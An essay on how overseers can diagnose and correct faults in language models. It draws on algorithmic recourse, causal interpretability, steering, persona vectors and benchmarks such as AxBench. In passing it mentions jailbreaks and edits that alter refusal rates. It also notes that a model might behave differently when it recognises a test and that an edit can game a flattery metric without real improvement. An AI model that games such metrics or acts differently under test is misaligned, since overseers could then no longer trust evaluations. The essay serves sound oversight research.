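More than one graph can pass the test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. This can be computed from simpler logical steps in several ways. They tried only two such algorithms, and both passed perfectly, each at several places in the network. When they instead looked for circuits (subsets of the network) first and then interpreted them, they found many circuits that reproduced the behaviour without error, and more than one consistent interpretation of a given circuit.

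Large language models perform richer tasks, which rule out more candidate explanations, but they also contain far more places to look, too many for anyone to check. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique, or whether it only needs to support prediction and control. The weaker requirement seems reasonable for an overseer who stays within the conditions the tests covered, since two incompatible graphs that both predict the effect of a planned change are equally good guides to that change. On untested inputs or intervention strengths, however, the graphs may disagree.

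A deeper objection is that an alignment map of unlimited complexity can match any network to any algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved this under fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs produce different activations. A sufficiently complex map can then decode the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's steps itself, and write back whatever activations produce the required output.

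Flexible maps can match an algorithm to a model's internal features even when the model can't do the task. One test used the task of completing a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name. Flexible maps matched an algorithm for this task with 100% accuracy to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They also matched it to trained models too small to do the task. Linear maps avoid this problem but miss anything the model represents nonlinearly, and there is no agreed rule for how much flexibility to allow.

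Still, Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy as training progressed. A simple map that works on the trained model but fails on one with random weights is therefore better evidence than a high score alone. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) likewise recommend testing findings against explicit alternatives. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. They note that probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

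The features in a graph can be as uncertain as its arrows. Joshi and colleagues use the statistical term identifiability for whether the evidence singles out one answer. Reconstruction error alone does not single out a set of features, because an encoder can mix the features in a reversible way and a decoder can unmix them without changing the error. For example, features for speech and music could become two different blends of both. The sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder rules out many such mixtures but does not guarantee a unique solution. A variant provably recovers the concepts, apart from their order and scale, if it is trained on pairs of examples in which the concepts change in sufficiently varied ways.

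How much of the causal structure an overseer needs to know depends on the intervention. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may require identifying only the right subspace for a group of related concepts, while editing a piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual concepts. An overseer unsure how a subspace divides into concepts could therefore have grounds to steer with it, but not to edit one concept within it.

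### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about a model's internals using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which ranks questions by the evidence they require. In their example, activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse. This association supports the claim that one can read refusal from the layer, but not that the layer computes it.

To intervene, the overseer replaces those activations and measures how often the model refuses. If the rate changes, the overseer knows that acting there affects refusal on the prompts tested. Other mechanisms may also be involved, and the change may not hold against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). Joshi and colleagues point out that such an experiment shows the change is sufficient to alter behaviour, not that the component was necessary. Similarly, a steering vector that reliably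 produces refusal lets the overseer control it, but may work through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

A counterfactual claim is about one occasion. Suppose someone has jailbroken the model with a particular prompt, and the overseer asks which change in activations would have made it refuse. The answer applies to that run, and extending it to other prompts requires a causal model of how the relevant variables produce refusal.

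Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supports. The count depends on reading common verbs such as "encodes" as causal, though some researchers may use them more loosely. They attribute the problem to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

### Whether a rerun settles the counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This is clearly right for people, as the training course showed, but too pessimistic for a network's raw activations. An overseer can rerun the same case with one activation vector replaced, keeping everything else the same, and observe both outcomes. If the model now refuses, then that replacement would have made it refuse in the original run.

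The same difficulty arises when the claim is about a concept. Suppose an activation vector has two coordinates, x and y, and the model refuses when x + y is above 3. The overseer's probe for "this request is harmful" reads only x. On the jailbroken prompt, both coordinates are 1. Would the model have refused if the harmfulness reading had been 2? Changing x alone gives 2 + 1 = 3, and the model complies. But if y normally rises with x when a request is recognisably harmful, the sum would be 2 + 2 = 4, and the model would refuse. Both reruns compute the model's response exactly, but they give opposite answers because the question doesn't specify what happens to y.

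Joshi and colleagues make the same point in general terms when they ask for a structural model that specifies what stays fixed. They leave open when activation patching in transformers gives the same result as a true counterfactual. This depends partly on whether the overseer wants to know a component's direct effect or its total effect.

A rerun also shows only how the network itself responds. If the model is working as an agent, its changed output may lead a user to reply differently or a website to return another page. The overseer has no record of these responses and has to predict them, which is roughly the position the bank is in.

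For a lasting correction, the effect across many prompts matters more than any single run, so the method based on similar people can be adapted to use prompts instead. The overseer can collect prompts on which the fault occurs, try each candidate intervention on them, and require the average result to exceed a threshold by γ standard deviations. Suppose one vector raises the probability of refusing harmful requests to an average of 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and another raises it to 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.10. With γ = 2, subtracting two standard deviations from each average gives 0.40 for the first and 0.60 for the second, so the overseer would choose the second. Applying this rule to models is an inference from recourse, where Karimi and colleagues tested it only on simulated applicants. It also assumes that the collected prompts resemble those the model will receive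 later, which is unlikely when people are searching for new jailbreaks.

### How far full accounts of mechanisms have come

A complete and correct graph of a model's concepts would remove much of this uncertainty. Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued something close to it, by decomposing networks into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team has moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within about 18 months. Producing a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic uses monitors based on tools that do this, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

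This shift has happened partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and partly because people need to investigate incidents, which often means asking what factors led a model to a particular decision. That is a counterfactual question about one run, so investigators can make some progress without a full causal graph by changing a factor and running the model again.

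Tools that translate activations into words don't supply the missing causal graph. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. The training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. Good reconstruction shows that the words carry information about the activations, which is evidence of association. In their audits, the researchers used other methods to corroborate what the descriptions suggested.

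A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring progress by results. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that are consistent with passing the test but failing in real use. They cite edits that stop working when someone rewords the prompt. An overseer can accept a correction without a full explanation, but the less complete the explanation, the more varied the testing has to be.

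Some researchers are more optimistic about full accounts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1, an early image model that did much to persuade the field of superposition. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture and weak tools, and reports that after ordinary improvements 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neurons in the MLP layers of language models are also sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. All of these researchers work at or with Goodfire. Cammarata calls the broader claim a working hypothesis. If it holds, overseers could use units that the network itself defines, instead of features that vary from one sparse autoencoder to the next.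 They would still have to establish how those neurons combine to produce a behaviour, and in the tiny networks that computed "exclusive or", several explanations were consistent even when every neuron could be observed.

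## Cost, plausible internal states, and cases with no acceptable intervention

Even an applicant who knew the true structural equations would still have to choose among the actions that work. Karimi and colleagues recommend the cheapest, and write the choice as

minimise cost(A; x) subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x), x′ ∈ P and A ∈ F.

A is a set of interventions, x is the applicant's current features, and h is the bank's decision. x′ is the applicant's features after all the effects of A, including those on variables the applicant did not change directly. F contains the feasible actions, and P contains the plausible results. Ustun and colleagues used x + a instead of x′, which left out the effects on variables the applicant did not change directly.

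If an action taken from a counterfactual explanation is feasible and works, it is one of the candidates in this problem, so it can't cost less than the solution. Karimi and colleagues measured the difference for 50 people in the German credit data whom a model had rated as risks. Actions taken from explanations cost on average 39% more when the model was a logistic regression and 65% more when it was a decision tree. The cost of an action was the sum of the changes the person made directly, each as a fraction of that feature's range. They estimated the structural equations by linear regression, so these differences are only as reliable as those equations.

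Cost differs from distance because distance includes feature changes that take no effort. In the loan example, Karimi and colleagues' figures imply that $4,000 of salary counts about as much as $1,000 of savings. If each of these amounts is one unit, depositing $5,000 costs 5 units and moves the applicant 5 units. The $10,000 raise costs only 2.5 units but moves the applicant 5.5, because savings also rise by $3,000. The raise therefore moves the applicant farther at half the cost. Distance can also understate cost, because it leaves out the effort of holding a variable still, such as keeping savings constant during a raise.

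### What an internal edit costs

For an overseer, the nearest thing to distance is the size of the edit. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) shows how to find the smallest change to one layer's weights that gives acceptable outputs on a chosen list of inputs. In its worked example, the changes to four weights, Δ₁ to Δ₄, must satisfy

−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ ≤ −0.8

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 0.

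The first line requires Δ₂ to be at least 0.6. With Δ₂ at 0.6, the second line requires 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ to be at least 1.7. Increasing Δ₃ meets this requirement with a smaller total change than increasing Δ₄, because each unit of Δ₃ adds 1.5 to the sum and each unit of Δ₄ adds 1. The smallest repair therefore has Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ ≈ 1.13 and no other changes. This is a linear program, which computers can solve exactly.

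But a small edit isn't necessarily a cheap one, and edits of equal size can have very different effects. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, steered models to answer in another language. Steering a small Qwen model along its language direction made 99.4% of the characters in its answers Chinese, whereas a random change of the same size produced 2.7%. Srivastav also gave this model 200 school science questions under four conditions:

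| Condition | Correct answers | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 85.5% | 70.5% |
| Moderate steering | 80.5% | 98.0% |
| Strong steering | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Most of the loss under moderate steering came from answers in an unusable format. Of the 174 usable answers, 92.5% were correct. Strong steering achieved the intended change in every case but left no usable answers. An overseer who judged it by the language of the output would rate it the best of the four.

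The prompt also did fairly well, and the difference in accuracy between the prompt and moderate steering could be due to chance. Writing a prompt takes little work and no access to the model's internals, so an overseer who can accept a partial change may not need an internal edit.

### Persona vectors

The cost also depends on when a developer intervenes, and research on persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, allows a comparison. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations for a character trait, such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) or hallucination (stating invented things as fact). According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), finding one requires only a description of the trait in words. Researchers generate responses with and without the trait, build a steering vector from the two groups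 in the usual way, and choose the layer where the vector has the strongest effect.

A developer can suppress the trait by subtracting the vector while the model runs. In preventative steering, the developer instead adds the vector during further training and removes it afterwards. Because the vector supplies the trait during training, the training data put less pressure on the weights to produce it.

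Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared steering at run time with preventative steering on a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained the model on 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended. Its accuracy on these facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but such training can also make a model more likely to invent answers, or hallucinate. Both kinds of steering could bring hallucination back to its original level, but at the strength this required, accuracy on the new facts fell to 37% with steering at run time and to 79% with preventative steering. Only steering at run time lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

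Preventative steering therefore caused the model to lose much less knowledge. But it requires control over training, so a developer who finds the fault in a finished model would have to train it again.

MMLU scores can also miss side effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on examples of hallucination or sycophancy while applying preventative steering at various strengths. MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 percentage points in any series of tests, but the models' refusals of harmful requests changed a lot. With the strongest hallucination steering, the success rate of harmful requests on one test fell from 61% to 22% in Llama, from 72% to 4% in the smaller Qwen model and from 91% to 6% in the larger one. Hallucination, the target of that steering, fell much less and stayed at 70% or above in all three models.

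That side effect was welcome, and much of it may have restored refusals that training on the hallucination examples seems to have weakened. Sycophancy steering had mixed effects. In Llama, harmful requests succeeded more often on one test (11.9%, up from 8.2%) and less often on another, XSTest. In the larger Qwen model, compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Tang and colleagues ran each condition once and reported no confidence intervals, so the smaller shifts may be noise.

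These costs have no common unit, and they fall on different people. An applicant has to do the work of getting a raise, whereas a model's users are affected when an edit removes facts or weakens refusals. A developer who minimised only their own labour could choose an edit that harms everyone else. As with the constraints in the recourse problem, the developer could instead set limits on lost capability and on changes in refusal, then look for the edit that takes the least work within those limits.

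### Activations that a model never produces

Recourse researchers also require an action to lead to a plausible state. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) combines this requirement with rules about what people can do. For example, a recommendation to get more education must also increase the person's age. A separate penalty, based on the "local outlier factor", discourages results unlike those of real people. This factor compares how crowded the data are around a point with how crowded they are around its neighbours. A value near 1 is ordinary, and a much larger value indicates an isolated point, where the model's decisions are less reliable.

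An overseer can set an activation to any number, so an internal state can easily be feasible without being plausible. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that a steered state almost never exactly matches a state that some prompt would produce. Making a model misbehave by steering it therefore doesn't show that a user could get the same behaviour with a prompt. But prompts are countable and activation vectors form a continuum, so a steered state could lack an exact match and still be almost identical to a natural state. How far the steered state is from natural ones, and how that difference affects later layers, matter more than whether the match is exact.

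Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, measured how far three common methods move activations from their natural distribution: adding an average difference, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping part of one run's activations into another. All three moved activations away from it. To see why swapping can do this, suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside. Similarly, no real person has a 20-year-old's age and a 60-year-old's credit history.

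Some departures are harmless because they have no effect on later layers. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then adding v does not change that layer's output. Other departures activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs.

They built a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. One of its units outputs x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. The unit outputs zero on every natural input in the example. Suppose an overseer tries to change a classification from B to A by adding the average difference between the classes, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The B input (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), the unit outputs 0.5, and the network classifies the input as A. The steering works, but through a unit that the network never uses to recognise A.

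An overseer who only wanted a different output might not object to the steered state. But in an extended version of the network, the same state produced a third class, C, when the context value was between 0.75 and 1. Class C normally requires a value above 1. An overseer who had tested only lower values would have missed this, and nobody can test every context.

Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by training the method that swaps activations with an added penalty, which pulls each altered state towards the average of natural states that should represent the same thing. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, moderate penalties brought the altered states closer to natural ones without making the interventions less accurate. In a synthetic task, interventions trained with the penalty also worked better on classes left out of training. They caution that staying closer to natural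 states makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers had already argued about a special case of this problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patching along a single direction v, which changes only the part of the activation that lies along v. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between two prompts, at 1 for prompt A and −1 for prompt B, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second would affect the output, but it is 0 for both prompts. The activations are then (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Patching from A into B along the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2, gives

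(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second coordinate is now 1, a value it had for neither prompt, and the output changes. A researcher might conclude that the model uses the diagonal direction to represent the difference between the prompts, although it normally uses neither coordinate for this. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion and reported cases in real language models. They also showed that some weight edits can work the same way, which may explain why methods such as ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't store it.

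In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion", arguing that such cases are facts about how networks represent things. They also criticised the test for illusions, which removes the part of a direction that the next layer ignores and checks how much of the patch's effect remains. The test would reject the direction that everyone agrees is correct in Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, because that direction keeps only 20% of its effect. Wu and colleagues found the evidence from real models weak too, because in one experiment the patches in MLP layers produced the intended name at most 4.2% of the time.

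The criticism of the test is convincing, but the possibility shown by the two-coordinate example remains. Christopher Potts co-wrote both the reply and Grant and colleagues' later paper, which treats such dormant directions as one form of departure from natural activations. An overseer can use a dormant direction for control if it works reliably, but the mechanism that caused the fault may still be intact.

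### Proving that no action will help

The minimal-intervention problem may also have no solution. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) gives an invented example in which a lender considers only whether people have applied before and whether they are 60 or over. Each answer can change from no to yes but not back. The most accurate model refuses only the 42 people for whom both answers are yes. None of them can do anything to change the decision, including the 15 who would have repaid the loan.

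To detect such cases, Kothari and colleagues compute a person's reachable set, every combination of features the person could attain. A program finds the smallest permitted action, records the result, excludes that action and repeats until none is left. It then obtains the model's decision for every member of the set. A single approval proves that recourse exists. If there are no approvals, the method reports preclusion when the set is complete and abstains when it is incomplete, because only a complete set proves preclusion.

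On one set of credit data, 22% to 31% of the people refused credit had no recourse, depending on the type of model. Two of the models were about equally accurate but differed by 9 percentage points in this share, so a lender could leave fewer people without recourse just by choosing the model with the lower share. DiCE, an existing tool that searches for counterfactual explanations, was unreliable. For one model, it recommended impossible changes to 42.1% of the people refused and found nothing for another 42.7%, about half of whom did have recourse.

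Reachable sets work only for features with a limited number of values and cover one person at a time. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) certify preclusion for whole groups when the model is linear. Their method uses the fact, known as Farkas' lemma, that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them is a contradiction. Anyone can check this contradiction with simple arithmetic. For example, suppose approval requires a score s of at least 10, and no permitted action can raise s above 8. The approval requirement can be written as −s ≤ −10, and adding this to s ≤ 8 gives 0 ≤ −2, which is false.

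Lawless and colleagues examined a Pennsylvania tool that scores offenders' risk of reoffending. They found two groups, defined only by age and gender, that could never receive a low-risk rating, whatever their criminal record. The audit required the scoring formula but no data about offenders.

Preclusion is sometimes desirable. Kothari and colleagues point out that a content filter should give fixed decisions, so that people who post malicious material can't evade it. Similarly, a developer wants a model to keep refusing a dangerous request no matter what the user types.

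### What a certificate for internal edits would need

A comparable certificate for a model would prove that no permitted edit corrects the fault. It would need a precise list of permitted edits, because a developer who may change anything can always prevent a bad output, for example by making the model refuse every request. It would also need a precise definition of acceptable behaviour.

Proving that no acceptable edit to a model exists is harder than proving that an applicant has no recourse, which only requires showing that every available action fails in one case. An edit to a model has to work on all the relevant inputs, so the proof must show that every permitted edit fails on at least one of them. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies a version of this problem, which asks whether changing at most k weights can make a network's output acceptable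 for every input in some region. If each weight can take only a limited set of values, the problem belongs to the class Σ₂ᵖ, whose problems ask whether some choice succeeds against every possible challenge. If the weights can take any value, it belongs to a corresponding class for real numbers. These results are upper bounds on the difficulty and do not show that every case is hard, but they suggest that an exhaustive search through a large language model would be impractical.

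If the linear program for repairing a single layer has no solution, Farkas' lemma gives a proof that no change to that layer works. The proof would cover only a fixed list of inputs, and only a version of the network in which the edit cannot change which neurons are active. Other repairs might still succeed, such as the method in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), which leaves the existing weights alone and adds small patch networks around the faulty inputs. Both methods require acceptable outputs to be defined by mathematical constraints, and nobody knows how to write "does not deceive the user" in that form.

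An overseer of a language model usually knows only that a search for a working edit failed. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that a readout of an agent's activations could predict fairly well how settled its choice of action was. Yet steering towards a particular action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. The experiments covered only certain layers and directions, and they had no direction known to work in this model to check the method against. By Kothari and colleagues' standard, the overseer should abstain from judging whether a working edit exists. The flattery example shows why, since removing feature A failed but strengthening feature B worked. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) proposes predicting from the first few tokens whether a steering attempt will succeed. That could save time, but predicting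 that one attempt will fail doesn't show that every other edit would fail too.

### Retraining, restriction and withdrawal

An overseer of a large model may therefore have neither an acceptable edit nor a proof that none exists. Recourse research offers some guidance. Lawless and colleagues recommend checking for preclusion before deployment, because correcting fixed predictions afterward would involve training a new model, which can be slow and expensive, while the old one continues to do harm.

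What follows is inference. If the developer had a proof that no permitted edit works, it would make sense to stop searching and either retrain the model or reconsider the limits on permitted edits. Without a proof, the developer can reasonably keep searching, but this doesn't justify leaving the model in use meanwhile, because users encounter the fault whether or not a good edit exists.

Whether the model should stay in use depends on how much harm the fault can do while the developer searches for an edit, and whether the developer can contain it. If a model gives bad advice only about drug doses, the developer can block those questions and keep searching. If the fault is serious and the developer can't predict when it will occur, blocking particular uses won't contain it, and it is safer to withdraw the model until retraining has removed the fault. The developer should set limits on side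 effects and search time before starting, because it is tempting to relax them after weeks of work on an edit. An outside auditor who can't change the model can still report the fault and recommend a restriction, much as a precluded applicant can contest the bank's decision.

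## What counts as a successful correction

Before putting an edited model back into use, an overseer has to judge whether the edit worked. A similar question arises when an applicant makes a change to get a loan approved. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2023) bases its method on the difference between acceptance, which is a changed decision, and improvement, which is a change in the real condition that the decision should track. It calls acceptance without improvement "gaming". For example, an insurance customer can gain acceptance by buying a minivan without becoming a safer driver.

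In their main example, a hospital uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. The model uses symptoms, so a visitor might get in by taking cough drops, which don't treat the infection. A vaccination would reduce the risk of infection. Karimi and colleagues' causal method could recommend the cough drops too, because it models how a visitor's features affect one another but leaves out the infection.

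If the hospital retrained the model to rely less on symptoms, the model would become less accurate, because symptoms are good evidence of infection in people who haven't tried to hide them. König and colleagues therefore leave the model's use of symptoms alone and change the advice. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* that most recourse methods still don't account for whether their recommendations bring real improvement.

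### Requiring a probability of improvement

Let Y = 1 mean that the real condition is favourable, for example that the visitor is not infected. The method then solves

minimise cost(a; x) subject to P(Y = 1 after action a, given x) ≥ p.

The method looks for the easiest action that gives this person at least a probability p of being in the favourable condition. Someone who knows all the structural equations, including the one for Y, can calculate this probability for the individual by abduction, as in the loan example. Because nobody has observed whether the visitor is infected now, the method does the calculation for both possibilities and weights the results by how likely each one is. Someone who knows only the causal graph can again use the average for similar people.

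The method never recommends cough drops, because only a cause of Y can change Y and every action takes some effort. The constraint doesn't depend on the model's decision. König and colleagues argue that also requiring acceptance would be pointless when improvement already leads to it, and would otherwise withhold helpful advice merely because the model's decision doesn't reflect the benefit.

They show instead how far improvement guarantees acceptance. Suppose the model accepts people who score above a threshold t, and its scores are still accurate after the action, so that the average score equals the probability of improvement. Let A be the proportion of people it accepts. Accepted people score at most 1 and the rest at most t, which gives

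p ≤ A + (1 − A)t, and therefore A ≥ (p − t) ÷ (1 − t).

With t = 0.5, the model accepts at least 90% of people when p = 0.95, but it might accept only half of them when p = 0.75.

The guarantee depends on the scores staying accurate. König and colleagues prove that an optimal model's scores stay accurate on average across similar people if actions change only causes of Y and there are no hidden common causes. Vaccination, for example, preserves the usual link between infection and symptoms, but cough drops break it. A guarantee for one individual requires another model that also uses the person's features from before the action and the action itself.

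König and colleagues tested the method on simulated people so that they could see who had really improved. In one data set, an employer uses programmers' experience, degree and activity on the code-sharing site GitHub to predict whether they have senior-level skill. The table shows results from *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* for individual recommendations with a target of 95%. Costs are comparable only within a data set.

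| Data | Method | Improved | Accepted | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Counterfactual explanation | 0% | 100% | 1.34 |
| Programmers | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 0.11 |
| Programmers | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| Covid | Counterfactual explanation | 0% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Covid | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 0.54 |
| Covid | Improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |
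| Every feature is a cause | Counterfactual explanation | 41% | 100% | 3.08 |
| Every feature is a cause | Causal recourse | 49% | 100% | 2.44 |
| Every feature is a cause | Improvement-focused | 95% | 100% | 4.08 |

The older methods recommended that programmers polish their GitHub profiles, for instance by adding contributions. The new one recommended getting a degree or more experience, which took about a hundred times as much effort as the easiest alternative. Gaming was impossible in the last data set, yet the older methods still improved fewer than half of the people. They stop as soon as the score passes 0.5, which means only an even chance of being in the favourable condition.

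The version that needs only the causal graph was less reliable. On the Covid data, 61% of people improved, against a target of 75%. Both versions used correct causal knowledge, which König and colleagues admit is rarely available in practice.

### What could improve in a model

Applying the distinction to overseers is an inference. Suppose a developer wants a model to stop flattering users, and measures flattery by having a second model grade its answers to 200 test prompts. An edit that suppresses phrases such as "great question" might improve the grades while the model still agrees with users' mistakes, much as cough drops relieve a cough without curing the illness. A better edit would make the model correct those mistakes, including in conversations unlike the test prompts.

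Even then, the source of the flattery could be intact. In the earlier example of flattery and restraint, strengthening feature B stopped the flattery on many prompts, but feature A still pushed the model towards it as strongly as before. A correction can therefore raise the measured score without changing behaviour elsewhere, and even one that changes behaviour widely can leave the cause of the original behaviour in place.

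One might object that a model has no true condition to improve. A borrower repays or defaults whatever the bank's score was, and a visitor is infected or not whatever the hospital's model predicts, but a model's flattery consists of what it writes. On this view, if there is no further fact behind the behaviour for a test to measure, improvement only means passing more tests.

The objection is right that nothing inside the model corresponds neatly to an infection. But the developer's 200 prompts are a small sample of the conversations the model will have with users, and how it behaves in those conversations doesn't depend on the test. The developer could treat that behaviour as the real condition, and look for the smallest edit after which the model gives a new user an acceptable answer with probability at least p.

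The number of conversations tested limits how low a failure rate a developer can establish. If a model fails in 1% of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 random ones is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A developer who sees no failures in 300 can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. At a million conversations a day, that could still mean almost 10,000 failures daily. The calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble future ones, that the developer didn't use them to choose the edit, and that the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

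An outcome outside the model, such as whether a patient had an iron deficiency or whether a program crashes, is a closer match for loan repayment. Such outcomes give the overseer an independent standard, but they may arrive late, and a model can reach a correct diagnosis for a bad reason. Many faults, including flattery, have no such outcome.

An overseer might also treat a change in the internal mechanism as the real test of a successful correction. If the overseer can show that a patient's hair colour no longer affects any part of the computation behind a medical recommendation, the result also applies to patients nobody has tested. But as Méloux and colleagues found in tiny networks, several accounts of a mechanism can fit the same evidence. A new mechanism could also produce the old fault, so changing the mechanism isn't valuable in itself.

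Behaviour in real use seems the best of these substitutes to aim at. Outside outcomes can help define acceptable behaviour, and evidence about mechanisms can support predictions about untested cases. Someone still has to decide what is acceptable, but recourse has the same problem. König and colleagues acknowledge that the target can be vague, as in hiring, where people disagree about what makes a good employee.

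### Criteria for corrections based on internal features

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose criteria for judging whether research on a model's internals is useful. Unlike recourse researchers, they also want explanations to lead to better models. They suggest four criteria for interventions that change a model's output.

One test is whether the correction does better than standard methods. Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers grade interpretability methods "on a curve" by comparing them only with one another. If a developer steers a model to refuse harmful requests, the result should be better than a well-written prompt or a little fine-tuning would achieve. A correction can work and still be a waste of effort if one sentence in the prompt would have done the same.

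Generalisation is the criterion closest to improvement as defined above. A finding should hold when the inputs, the random seed or the model's size changes, without researchers having to rediscover it. For an overseer who only needs to repair one model, variation in the inputs matters most. If a repair works in that model, its failure to transfer to another would be a poor reason to reject it.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly identifies the components that cause the behaviour. Researchers can test this by intervening on those components and checking whether the predicted change follows. For example, someone who thinks they have found the part of a model that compares items during sorting should be able to make the model swap two particular items. This test is stricter than showing that the output changes, since many disturbances can change the output.

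The last criterion, specificity, requires that the component explain the behaviour better than other candidates do, and that changing it not affect unrelated behaviour. Orgad and colleagues would check the second requirement with standard benchmarks. But the experiments on preventative steering showed that such benchmarks can miss a change in refusals, so an overseer would also need to test whatever behaviour matters most in that model's use.

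Orgad and colleagues also note that David Bau dissents, arguing for research driven by curiosity because nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. They accept that exploratory work has value without immediate applications. But an overseer with a faulty model in use has less freedom to explore, and Orgad and colleagues' criteria are a reasonable minimum for correcting that model.

### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

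The best-known comparison of this kind is *AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025). It measures how well different methods make a model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to ordinary instructions. It covered 500 concepts on two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, the researchers used five instructions to choose the best steering strength and another five to measure performance.

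A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, addressed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but any grade of zero makes the whole score zero. A model that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores zero.

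| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, fine-tuning that changes activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning through small added matrices | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 |

Prompting scored highest, at about 0.7 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one. ReFT-r1, the best steering method, did no better on the larger model than on the smaller one. Linear probes scored near the bottom, although they were among the best at detecting concepts. Wu and colleagues attribute the weak results for sparse autoencoders partly to poor labels, since automatic labelling tends to describe single words rather than broader ideas.

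Later research partly revised the result for sparse autoencoders. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, chose features by their effect on the output and nearly tripled the autoencoders' score. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features with the tags on posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and tuned the strength of each feature separately. For several forums, sparse autoencoders then matched AxBench's score for LoRA. The scores for prompting also rose, possibly because the new labels were simpler, and prompting remained ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful for research than in production.

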